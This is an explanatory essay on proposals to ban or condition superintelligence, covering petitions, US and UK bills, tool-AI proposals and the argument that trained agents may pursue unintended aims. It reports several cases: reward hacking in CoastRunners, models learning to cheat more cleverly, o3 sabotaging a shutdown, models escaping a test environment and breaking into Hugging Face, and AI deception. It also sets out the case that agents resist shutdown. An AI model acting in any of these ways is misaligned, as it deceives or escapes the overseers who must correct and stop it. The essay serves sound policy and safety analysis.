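# Should autonomous superintelligence need human oversight, public consent and proof of control?

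## The three conditions and who is asking for them

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* and invited people to sign it. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably". In a preamble, the institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and notes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building it in the coming decade.

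Even a system that beat most professionals at most office work would fall short of that bar. However, the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks" where the preamble uses "essentially all". The difference hardly matters for a petition, but a statute would need a single wording.

On 26 July 2026 the Statement's website showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō. Most of these came early. The institute's newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, put the total at almost 65,000 in the month of the launch. (The Future of Life Institute also keeps a list of its open letters, which has 134,015 for the same text. The two figures don't fit together, and the lower one is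 safer to quote.)

The organisers deliberately sought an unusual political mix of signatories. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed, which *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, an Associated Press report carried by Castanet, attributes to the organisers' wish to reach President Trump's supporters. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Other signatories include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award for work that underlies today's AI, along with evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. By the end of the first month, the institute counted eight Nobel laureates, as well as researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are among the companies trying to build the most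 capable systems.

The demand therefore comes from more than one party, and not only from outsiders. But the signatories disagree about what they signed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that reading it works like the licensing of a medicine, and the builder may proceed once it has shown that the system is safe. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that superintelligence would by definition be a power people could neither understand nor control. If so, no evidence could satisfy the condition of controllability, and the prohibition is permanent. Russell's description also leaves out public buy-in, which isn't a safety measure, since a population could refuse a system that every scientist thought safe.

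In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a letter with 31,810 signatures according to the institute's *FLI Open Letters*. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a priority. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it, as Fortune reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The 2025 Statement falls between the two, as the blogger thezvi argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, because its signatories want more than a declared priority but don't ask anyone to stop building ordinary AI.

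The statement's brevity drew the first serious criticism. The policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that nobody had explained how to carry out a moratorium or how hard that would be, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The essayist Scott Alexander replied that statements of consensus prompt people to work out the details. Both points seem right. The statement is unusable as law because it names no one to certify a consensus, no measure of buy-in and no test for when a system counts as superintelligence. A decision-maker mainly has to find out whether those gaps can be filled.

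### Human oversight as a condition of its own

The word "oversight" doesn't appear in the Statement's sentence, but "controllably" implies it, because nobody can control a system without being able to see what it is doing and correct or stop it in time. It still makes sense to treat oversight separately, because scientists reach a consensus before anyone builds the system, while people must be able to oversee it every day it runs.

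It became explicit on 4 March 2026, when a coalition that had met in New Orleans released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of 33 principles. One repeats the Statement's prohibition almost word for word, and the neighbouring principles describe what staying in charge would involve. People should have "authority and capacity to understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". Operators must be able to shut powerful systems down promptly, and nobody may design a system to resist shutdown, copy itself or improve itself autonomously. If a highly autonomous system is not obviously controllable, its developer must submit to review by a body with real power to prohibit development before it starts.

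Two kinds of oversight are mixed together there, and the coalition wants both. Operators watch and correct a running system, while an outside body watches the company and can refuse permission. Either can exist without the other. A country could have a strict regulator but systems too fast for any operator to follow, or a company could have attentive operators but no outside supervision.

By 23 November 2026 more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed. Hardin (2026), in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the supporters. The principles cover subjects as different as off-switches, children's attachment to chatbots, data privacy and executives' criminal liability, so a signature is weak evidence of what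 the signatory thinks about any one of them. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, endorsed only "the spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement asking for workers to have a say in when and how employers introduce AI.

Powerful figures in Silicon Valley and the White House oppose the coalition. They call the institute's work "doomerism" that will slow innovation and cede ground to China, according to *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*, an AFP report published in Dawn.

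During 2026 others took up parts of the demand, but their aims differ. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide ban. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he pointed to bills in Britain and the United States, and he dismissed as useless the "pacing", or deliberately slower development, that several chief executives had begun to call for. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition led by popular video makers, calls for such a slowdown through international agreements. In the autumn, researchers from 34 countries asked for independent oversight of the most advanced models and for developers to keep those models cut off from outside networks at first, as TVN24 reported in *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu*. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, refused to sign the appeal. He attributed that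 year's incidents of AI models breaking out of test environments mainly to engineering mistakes.

### How these systems come about and act

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is an enormous collection of numbers plus some fixed arithmetic that uses them to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Engineers write the arithmetic and a training procedure, but not the numbers, which start out random. The procedure takes a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this a vast number of times. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the procedure shifts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

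The engineers choose the text and the scoring, and they find out what they have made by testing it. An inspector couldn't look up a line of code that makes the system obey its operator. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects emergent behaviours, which appear without anybody having designed them, to become "increasingly difficult to predict". But people can overestimate a trained system's risks as well as underestimate them. OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, an early model, because it couldn't tell what the effects on society would be, and Altman now thinks the worry was unfounded.

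A language model by itself only produces text. Engineers connect it to other software to make an agent, a system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. The model receives a goal and a list of things it can do, such as running a program, searching the web or sending a message. It produces a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model produces the next command. This can go on for two steps or thousands.

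Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. It depends on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The same model has almost no autonomy when it suggests a reply that a clerk reads and sends, and a great deal when it runs the mailbox over a weekend. A company can therefore raise a system's autonomy without making the model more capable, by removing steps where a person has to approve its actions.

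Replacement and assistance are easiest to tell apart one decision at a time. A system replaces a person's judgement when it makes a decision the person used to make, and assists when it informs or carries out a decision a person still makes. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research staff ran 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour, and that people "still set research priorities and judge results", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. The agents are therefore assisting with priorities, but they have probably already replaced human judgement on many of the small choices in between, such as how to go about a repair. Whether their role in the top-level decisions remains assistance depends on whether the people judging the results can tell good from bad.

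The last pair of terms is alignment and control. A system is aligned if its aims and conduct match what its makers or users intend. People have control if they keep the power to direct, limit or shut down the system, whatever its aims are. Either can exist without the other. People can control a badly aligned system if it is kept in a sealed room with a working off switch. But if a perfectly aligned system runs a country's power grid, hospitals and banks, and nobody could turn it off without disaster, people don't control it. OpenAI conceded in November 2026 that even if alignment succeeds perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control", in *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal for limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. So evidence that a system has good aims, however strong, doesn't meet the condition of controllability.

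### Replacement as a stated aim

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says that companies are in a "race to replace" people. This may be a campaigner's caricature, but it has some basis in what the companies have written. OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), defines the company's goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition describes an ability and does not oblige employers to dismiss anyone. But a system that does most paid work better than people do, without a person deciding each step, is a substitute for the worker, and that seems to be why the definition includes the word "autonomous".

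OpenAI's leaders say this account is incomplete. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, write that AI should widen what people can do for themselves. They reject "systems that replace human judgment about what matters", and think that automating everything would be both unfulfilling and dangerous. The same essay lists an automated AI researcher as one of their three main goals. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research alongside its staff. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, similarly announced in a post that "superintelligence is arriving" and would vastly outperform the best humans, but rejected any "handover" of society to it, as covered in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

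These companies intend to replace human work but say they will leave people to judge which goals to pursue. The critics doubt that the work and the judgement can be separated so neatly. A researcher who no longer does research may not stay good at judging which research is worth doing, and an official who can't follow the analysis must rely mostly on trust.

OpenAI's leaders also accept something close to each of the three conditions. Altman and Pachocki want powerful systems to be "subject to human control", and they support an international body that could slow development. Altman wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not only by laboratories. But the Statement's signatories want the conditions met before anyone builds superintelligence, while Altman's method is to advance carefully, release each system, see what happens and adjust. That method works as long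 as no single mistake is too big to recover from.

### The judgements to make

Someone who has to vote on the demand, or advise on it, can't settle it with one verdict on AI. It breaks up into narrower judgements:

1. Which systems do the conditions cover, and could a regulator tell one when it saw it?
2. How likely is it that such a system would pursue aims its makers never intended, and how bad would that be?
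3. What would people lose even if the system did exactly what its makers intended?
4. When does a human veto improve the outcome, given that people also make mistakes?
5. Does human oversight work in practice, with real operators under time pressure?
6. What evidence would be strong enough to count as a guarantee of control?
7. Do scientists agree, and who decides that they do?
8. Has the public consented, and by what procedure could it?
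9. What does waiting cost, in cures and prosperity that come later or not at all?
10. Could governments enforce the conditions, at home and against a rival state that rejects them?

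## Deciding which systems the conditions cover

A company planning a new AI system needs to know in advance whether the law would forbid it, but the Statement provides no test for this. Two bills from September 2026, one American and one British, propose more exact criteria, as does an essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. The American bill classifies systems by what they can do, the British bill by the harm they could cause, and Aguirre by a combination of three properties.

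### Two bills and an essay

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligence if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

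Nobody could ever develop or deploy such a system. Other advanced AI would be paused until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Firms would then have to submit their plans before development and get the department's approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would monitor the most advanced systems throughout their lives. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence it found, and would work with the State Department towards international agreements.

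The British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a few days later, covers any AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. The definition doesn't mention how intelligent the system is. Sobel defines the systems by outcome because he sees superintelligence mainly as a security threat. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he argues that no country could possess it as a weapon, because it would be "a threat actor in its own right".

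Nobody could safely find out by experiment whether a system can defeat the police and the army. Most of the substance therefore lies in what the bill calls precursors, which are things that come before superintelligence and are easier to observe. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, its full draft, deals with them in three ways:

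- **Computing power.** The minister would keep a public register of major suppliers, who would have to record which customers they serve.
- **Skills.** The draft names breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise it with little or no meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, for example by filtering the training data.
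- **Automated AI research.** The draft bans this outright where AI systems influence the aims or methods of the research and no person has specified or approved those in advance of each important stage.

Both bills go further than the Statement, whose prohibition could be lifted. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence, and ControlAI's draft has no procedure for lifting its ban. A legislator who supports the three conditions but not a permanent ban would have to amend either bill.

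In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre objects that the phrase "human-level AI" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. He instead considers three properties separately: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Many existing systems are high in one or two of these. He defines artificial general intelligence as a system that has all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and he argues that this combination would let companies replace people wholesale. He would bar such systems, and especially the far more capable ones he calls superintelligence. His threshold is therefore lower than the Statement's, which forbids only systems that significantly outperform everyone.

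A similar definition of superintelligence already appears in S. 2938, another US Senate bill. It combines long-term autonomous operation with superhuman cognitive performance, according to a summary by Congress Docket.

### Four systems under the three tests

The table covers four examples: a program that predicts a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, a chatbot that drafts a letter for a doctor to check and send, a coding agent whose changes a programmer approves, and a fleet of agents that carries out AI research without supervision. None of the authors has classified these examples, so the verdicts come from applying their wording, and some are debatable.

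| System | Sanders and Casar, as announced (capability) | Sobel (outcome) | Aguirre (autonomy, generality and intelligence together) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Outside: better than people, but at one task | Outside: it can't obstruct any authority | Outside: high in intelligence only |
| Chatbot drafting a doctor's letter | Probably inside: the model behind it matches people at many tasks | Outside in this use | Outside: general and capable, but the doctor decides |
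| Coding agent with human approval | Probably inside, because of the model behind it | Outside, unless it could break into government systems and do serious damage | Outside while the programmer really decides |
| Unsupervised fleet doing AI research | Probably inside, because of the models behind it | Outside the definition until it could defeat the authorities, but the research is a separate offence | Inside if the agents match top people across many fields |

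The protein predictor is the only system on which all three tests give the same clear answer. The tests differ most on the chatbot and the coding agent, because the two could easily run on the same model. Sanders and Casar describe what a model can do, so they would have to treat both products alike. Aguirre's answer depends partly on the software around the model and on who triggers the action.

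Aguirre's approach seems closer to what most people worry about, since few of them object to an AI drafting a letter that a doctor reads before sending. But it is awkward for a ban on development. A company could train a model of top human ability in every field and sell it as a chatbot, which would fall outside Aguirre's test. A week later it could connect the same model to a bank account and a set of programs, and remove the approval steps. The American bill guards against this with its phrase about easy modification. If a drafter added that phrase to Aguirre's test, though, the autonomy criterion would exclude almost no general systems, because engineers can turn almost any general chatbot into an agent. The test would in effect become a capability test, with a much higher threshold than the one Sanders and Casar announced. That may well be the best available version for the training stage,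 with autonomy regulated separately once the model is in use.

The British bill has the opposite problem, because it might cover narrow systems that nobody would call superintelligent. Its definition doesn't require a system to act independently, although its list of precursor skills does. A hostile state's program for paralysing police communications might qualify if it learned from experience and did enough damage. Sobel's separate proposal for an emergency off switch avoids this problem by covering systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

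Much of the British bill depends on the precursors, as an incident from July 2026 illustrates. Mondaq (2026) reports that a combination of OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Because the victim was a company and not a public authority, the break-in alone wouldn't make those models superintelligent under the bill, but it would be strong evidence of a precursor, the ability to get into computer systems independently. Under ControlAI's draft, anyone who then set out to make the models materially better at this would be committing an offence. The offence could cover much of ordinary development, since practice at writing software probably makes a model better at attacking software too. To address this, the draft would have the minister regulate capabilities likely to produce such spillovers.

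The draft covers the research fleet for a different reason: no person approves its aims and methods. For the precursor skills, the draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory". For automated research, the test is only whether a natural person specified or approved the work, and the draft sets no standard for the approval. A laboratory could apparently pass this test by having an employee click "approve" before each stage without understanding what came next. A court might not accept that, but the legislator could close the loophole by applying the "nominal or perfunctory" exclusion to automated research too.

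### Whether the American wording covers models already on sale

Read literally, the definition announced on 3 September probably covers some existing systems. The summary does not specify which humans a system must match. If they are ordinary adults, a model that translates, writes programs, answers legal questions and summarises medical papers already matches them over a broad range of tasks. In 2025, Aguirre thought that general-purpose systems already matched typical people on a wide variety of tasks and experts in some fields. If the comparison is with the best person in each field, it is much less clear whether the definition covers any existing system.

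According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people, whereas Sanders and Casar require only that a system match them. An executive who made Brockman's remark with the bill in force would therefore come close to admitting an offence.

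The sponsors seem to have noticed this problem. When they introduced the bill on 23 September, their press release (in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*) described superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". That description no longer covers a system that only equals people, and "most domains" is harder to satisfy than "a broad range". But the release doesn't specify which people the AI must exceed, and a determined prosecutor could argue that the best current models exceed the average adult in most fields of mental work.

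The bill is widened further by a provision Casar highlighted, which bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Without thresholds, the ban would cover many systems, since any model that can bluff in a card game has some capacity to deceive people. Pinsent Masons mentions a disclosed case in which an AI tool used deception to pursue its objective, so this ability already exists. The ban might even cover the protein predictor, if giving a weapons designer slight help counts.

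Casar said on a press call that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. There is no reason to doubt him, but companies would be bound only by the bill's text. To match his stated intention, the bill would need to specify whose performance sets the standard, which fields count, and how much deception or weapons assistance is too much. Otherwise, the new department would make most of the decisions that Congress appears to be making.

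### Systems that leave people deciding

If the line falls near Aguirre's, many AI systems would remain lawful, and several people have proposed what companies should build within those limits. In each proposal, a person still makes the decisions.

Aguirre's alternative is tool AI. The tools can be extremely capable, as long as they don't combine all three of his properties. He expects them to be more predictable, and gives the example of a first-rate chess program. It makes moves that no human could foresee, because otherwise the human could beat it, but it never does anything except play chess. A general-purpose system can surprise its makers both in its results and in the kinds of things it does. Aguirre also thinks people could use tools to get the benefits they hope for from AGI, such as new technologies.

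Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, wants to keep the word "superintelligence" but change what it refers to. In *Mustafa Suleyman warns against the creation of entirely unbounded, autonomous advanced AI*, he proposes a "humanist superintelligence" that would excel in particular domains and stay subordinate to people. His clearest example is a system that diagnoses illness at expert level or better and gives a doctor or patient a diagnosis to act on. Such a system wouldn't be superintelligence as the Statement uses the word, or even by the definition in Suleyman's own essay, which is AI that exceeds human performance at all tasks. So the Statement's signatories could accept his diagnostic system without changing their position.

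Some of Suleyman's programme may fall outside narrow domains. He also looks forward to AI companions that lighten the mental load of daily life, raise productivity and teach each pupil individually. A companion that could do all that would be a very general product. Its safety would depend on the other half of his proposal, that the system should be contained and share human values, and he concedes that nobody yet has reassuring answers about how to achieve this. "Humanist" currently describes what Microsoft hopes to build, so a regulator would still need a test for whether a given product qualified.

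In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" without goals. It has two parts. One produces theories that might explain the available data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other answers questions by weighing what all the plausible theories imply, and gives a probability that reflects how uncertain the evidence is. If two theories fit the data equally well but disagree about a drug's side effects, the system should report the disagreement rather than pick the more confidently stated theory.

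The Scientist AI's training is also supposed to reward only accurate probabilities, whereas the scoring stage of a chatbot's training can reward an answer for pleasing the judge. Bengio's group hopes the system would help researchers form hypotheses and act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance that the action would cause harm, and other software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit. Bengio has founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea.

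### The pull from tools to agents

All three proposals face an argument that is older than any of them. In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argued that tools won't remain tools, because agents are more useful. (The title is a joke about incentives and doesn't attribute wants to software.)

His argument is partly economic. A tool that recommends actions has to wait for a person to carry them out, and that person is slow, costs money and sometimes makes the result worse. A firm that lets its system act directly will get more done than a competitor that doesn't, and the gap widens as the system becomes faster and better. He also argues that a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiment to run or how long to work on a hard case will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever its makers provide.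 If so, a company that stuck to tools would end up with systems that were less intelligent as well as less convenient.

The decade since then has mostly supported Branwen's argument. Companies that began with chatbots now run the same models as agents for long stretches, as OpenAI's research staff do. The coding agent in the table is an intermediate case that may not last, because a programmer who has approved five hundred changes without finding a serious mistake has good reason to question whether she still needs to read them.

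One decent reply is that the economic half of the argument predicts what firms will do when they are free to choose, and a law is meant to change that. For example, a doctor has to sign a prescription even where a computer could issue it sooner. Aguirre argues more broadly that governments have closed off technologies before, including nuclear technologies and the bioengineering of humans. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because few ordinary businesses stood to gain from a nuclear bomb, while almost any business might gain from AI that does clerical work without rest. He also argues that the gain is partly an illusion, because a company or country that hands its decisions to AGI will lose power to the system rather than gain it. That would weaken the incentive if firms believed it, though they may not care if handing over decisions saves them money this year.

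The learning half of Branwen's argument leaves more room for regulation than its conclusion suggests. Choosing which calculation to do next is a different kind of action from moving money or sending messages. A regulator could let a system direct its own reading and reasoning but require a person to decide on anything that affects the outside world. Eric Drexler made a related point in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), arguing that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. None of them would need to pursue a long-term goal of its own. The fleet of research agents complicates this, though, because it also consists of parts doing bounded tasks, and nobody is supervising the whole.

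Bengio's guardrail is partly consistent with Branwen's point, because it is meant to check the actions of agents on the assumption that they will exist. But a machine that can predict consequences well enough to veto bad actions could also help to select effective ones. An engineer could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, and have ordinary software carry out the one that scores highest. The machine and the software would together form an agent, even though the machine itself had no goals.

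So a model that is now a tool may not remain one, and a certificate given to the model alone would soon be out of date. A rule requiring people to keep making the decisions must also apply to each deployment, including which programs the model can operate and what it may do without approval. This is more work for a regulator than inspecting a few large training runs, but it seems unavoidable for anyone who wants to permit tools and forbid turning them into autonomous agents.

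### Whether "superintelligence" is too vague for a law

Some people understandably think that legislators should avoid the term "superintelligence", given how much disagreement there is over where to draw the line. Mondaq points out that there is no universally accepted definition of artificial intelligence, let alone of superintelligence. Politicians are making matters worse. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, a usage that would extend the term to even simple AI, such as a phone's spelling checker.

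Max Tegmark answered the charge of vagueness by arguing that people were right to call for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", according to thezvi's account of the exchange. Dean Ball, a critic of the Statement, replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about what intelligence and superintelligence are.

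Tegmark is right about the order in which reforms happen, and his example is better than he may have realised. The British Parliament's Factory Act of 1833 forbade most textile mills to employ children under nine before England had a general system of birth registration. Mill owners relied on surgeons to certify that a child had the ordinary strength and appearance of a nine-year-old. This was a crude test of age, and people cheated, but the law could take effect and Parliament could improve it later.

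The history also helps show why Ball's reply still has force. Everyone agreed on what age was, even when nobody could prove a child's age, and a surgeon who misjudged one child did limited harm before the next inspection. There is no agreed scale for machine intelligence, and if the people who fear superintelligence are right, one mistaken certificate could be enough to cause the disaster they fear. Legislators therefore have a reason to draw the line early, even though doing so would forbid some harmless systems.

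Ball also objected to the "until proven safe" condition, because he couldn't see how existing research would proceed under it. He said he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The British draft shows that his worry has substance. Few laboratories would say their next model is meant to defeat the army, but many would be trying to improve skills close to the listed precursors. The draft leaves it to someone with relevant expertise to judge whether an improvement is "material", and it allows regulations to set thresholds that count as evidence without being conclusive. Regulators often work with such standards, but they are harder to justify in criminal law, where researchers ought to be able to tell beforehand whether an experiment is legal.

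A measurable trigger would help with that. S. 2938 classes a system as "advanced" if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and Congress Docket notes that an alternative definition could take effect if the Secretary of Energy proposed it and Congress approved. A company can work out that number before training starts. The count doesn't measure how clever or autonomous the system will be, and better methods will let developers do more with fewer operations, so it would make a bad definition of superintelligence. It could still serve much as the surgeon's certificate did, by settling which developers have to report their plans and submit to testing. The ban itself would depend on a definition that names the human standard and the fields to which it applies.

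## Weighing the risk that the system pursues the wrong aims

A legislator who knows which systems a ban would cover still has to decide whether they are dangerous enough to ban. The gravest fear is that a superintelligent agent would pursue aims nobody gave it, and that people couldn't stop it. Researchers have developed the argument for this over about twenty years. In outline it runs:

1. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the score only approximates what the engineers want.
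2. A system can score well in training for reasons that stop producing good behaviour when circumstances change.
3. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually achieve more of it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.
4. The more a system outperforms its overseers, the harder it is for them to notice and correct its mistakes.
5. So a superintelligent agent built by present methods might have aims its makers didn't intend, and might prevent them from correcting it.

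The claims about scores and about reasons are empirical, and researchers have found many examples of both. The claim about resources and shutdown is mostly conceptual because it follows from what it means to pursue a goal effectively, but whether a given trained system pursues goals that way is empirical. The difficulty of correction is also partly conceptual, since nobody can check work they can't follow, but we can learn only from experience how much help better tools can provide. The conclusion is about what might happen, and people who accept every premise still disagree about how likely it is.

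As Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, none of this assumes a conscious or hostile machine. They also warn that evidence for one step isn't evidence for the whole path, which is easy to forget when an alarming test result makes the news.

### What training rewards

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The engineers wanted it to win races, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players, even though its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race.

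Anyone watching could see that something was wrong, but such errors are harder to spot in language models, which are often trained on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater can only reward an answer that looks right to her. If she can't tell a correct proof from one that is wrong but plausible, the method reinforces both. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method and now leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, expects that it "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

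Penalties for cheating are only a partial remedy. They reduce the cheating that the scorer catches, but any it misses still earns full marks. In the lectures published with Wiblin in November 2026, Christiano says that models have sometimes learned to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

A system can also score well in training while pursuing the wrong aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. "Get the coin" and "run right" had earned the same score on every training level, so more training on those levels would not have separated them. The worry about superintelligence is similar, because a system that does what people ask only while they can check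 its behaviour would, during that time, act the same as one that always does what they ask.

Narrow training can also affect a model's behavior in ways nobody expected. Owain Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, and his team gave a language model narrow training on computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then began to praise dictators and offer malicious advice, according to BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*. A little good training might likewise improve a model's conduct in general, but nobody yet knows how to predict which lessons will spread.

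### Why different goals lead to the same behaviour

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that agents with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now called instrumental convergence, in *Superintelligence* (2014). An agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could make progress if switched off. Avoiding shutdown would therefore help either agent achieve its goal, even if it had no fear of death.

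Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). A toy case shows roughly how it works. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. Across all the ways of assigning four different values to these outcomes, shutdown gets the highest value in a quarter of cases, so the best policy in the other three quarters is to keep running. If a running agent can reach *n* outcomes, the share of goals for which it is best to keep running is *n*/(*n* + 1), which approaches 1 as *n* grows. The theorem shows that in any environment with a similar symmetry, the optimal policy for most goals keeps more options open.

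Turner and his colleagues wrote that their theorem doesn't prove that superintelligent machines would seek power. The theorem is about optimal policies, and trained systems are rarely optimal. It also assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. Its claim about "most" goals treats them as if they were chosen at random, but engineers are trying to produce one of the minority of goals for which stopping on request is the best outcome. The theorem does establish that this minority is small, so a developer who misses it at random will probably end up with a system that has a reason to resist being stopped.

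Experiments have found hints of such resistance, but they are hard to interpret. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a set of maths problems and warned it that a shutdown was coming. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown, despite instructions to allow it. Researchers at Google DeepMind then noticed that the instructions conflicted, because the model had also been told to finish the problems. Once they made clear that the shutdown took priority, the sabotage stopped. The result may therefore reflect muddled instructions more than self-preservation, though this is only mildly comforting because people often give muddled instructions.

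A superintelligence would presumably understand what its makers had wanted better than they did themselves, but that wouldn't make their wishes its goal. A tax adviser can know exactly what Parliament meant by a rule and still use the loophole. So a system clever enough to defeat humanity could still pursue a silly aim, contrary to an objection that Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* lists among common questions.

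### How autonomy makes an error permanent

When a chatbot drafts a bad letter and a doctor reads it before sending, she loses a minute. An agent that sends its own letters will keep making the mistake until somebody notices. If it goes wrong once in 10,000 steps and takes 100,000 steps overnight, it will have made about ten mistakes by morning. This is still an ordinary problem, because the hospital can apologise, restore its records and fix the agent.

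The error becomes lasting when it weakens the hospital's ability to detect it and switch the system off. A system with the wrong aim and enough skill could hide what it had done, copy itself elsewhere or make itself too useful to switch off. All of these are easier when no person has to approve each step. But human approval gives less protection as the system becomes more capable, because the person understands less of what she is approving.

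Automated AI research worries specialists most. Companies expect AI systems to train their successors, so a flaw could pass from one generation to the next with no person well placed to spot it. In *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, Lermen argues that oversight would break down at the scale of automated research, that each gain in capability would speed up the next, and that capability would grow faster than the work on alignment. The last claim seems the least certain, because automated researchers could also work on alignment.

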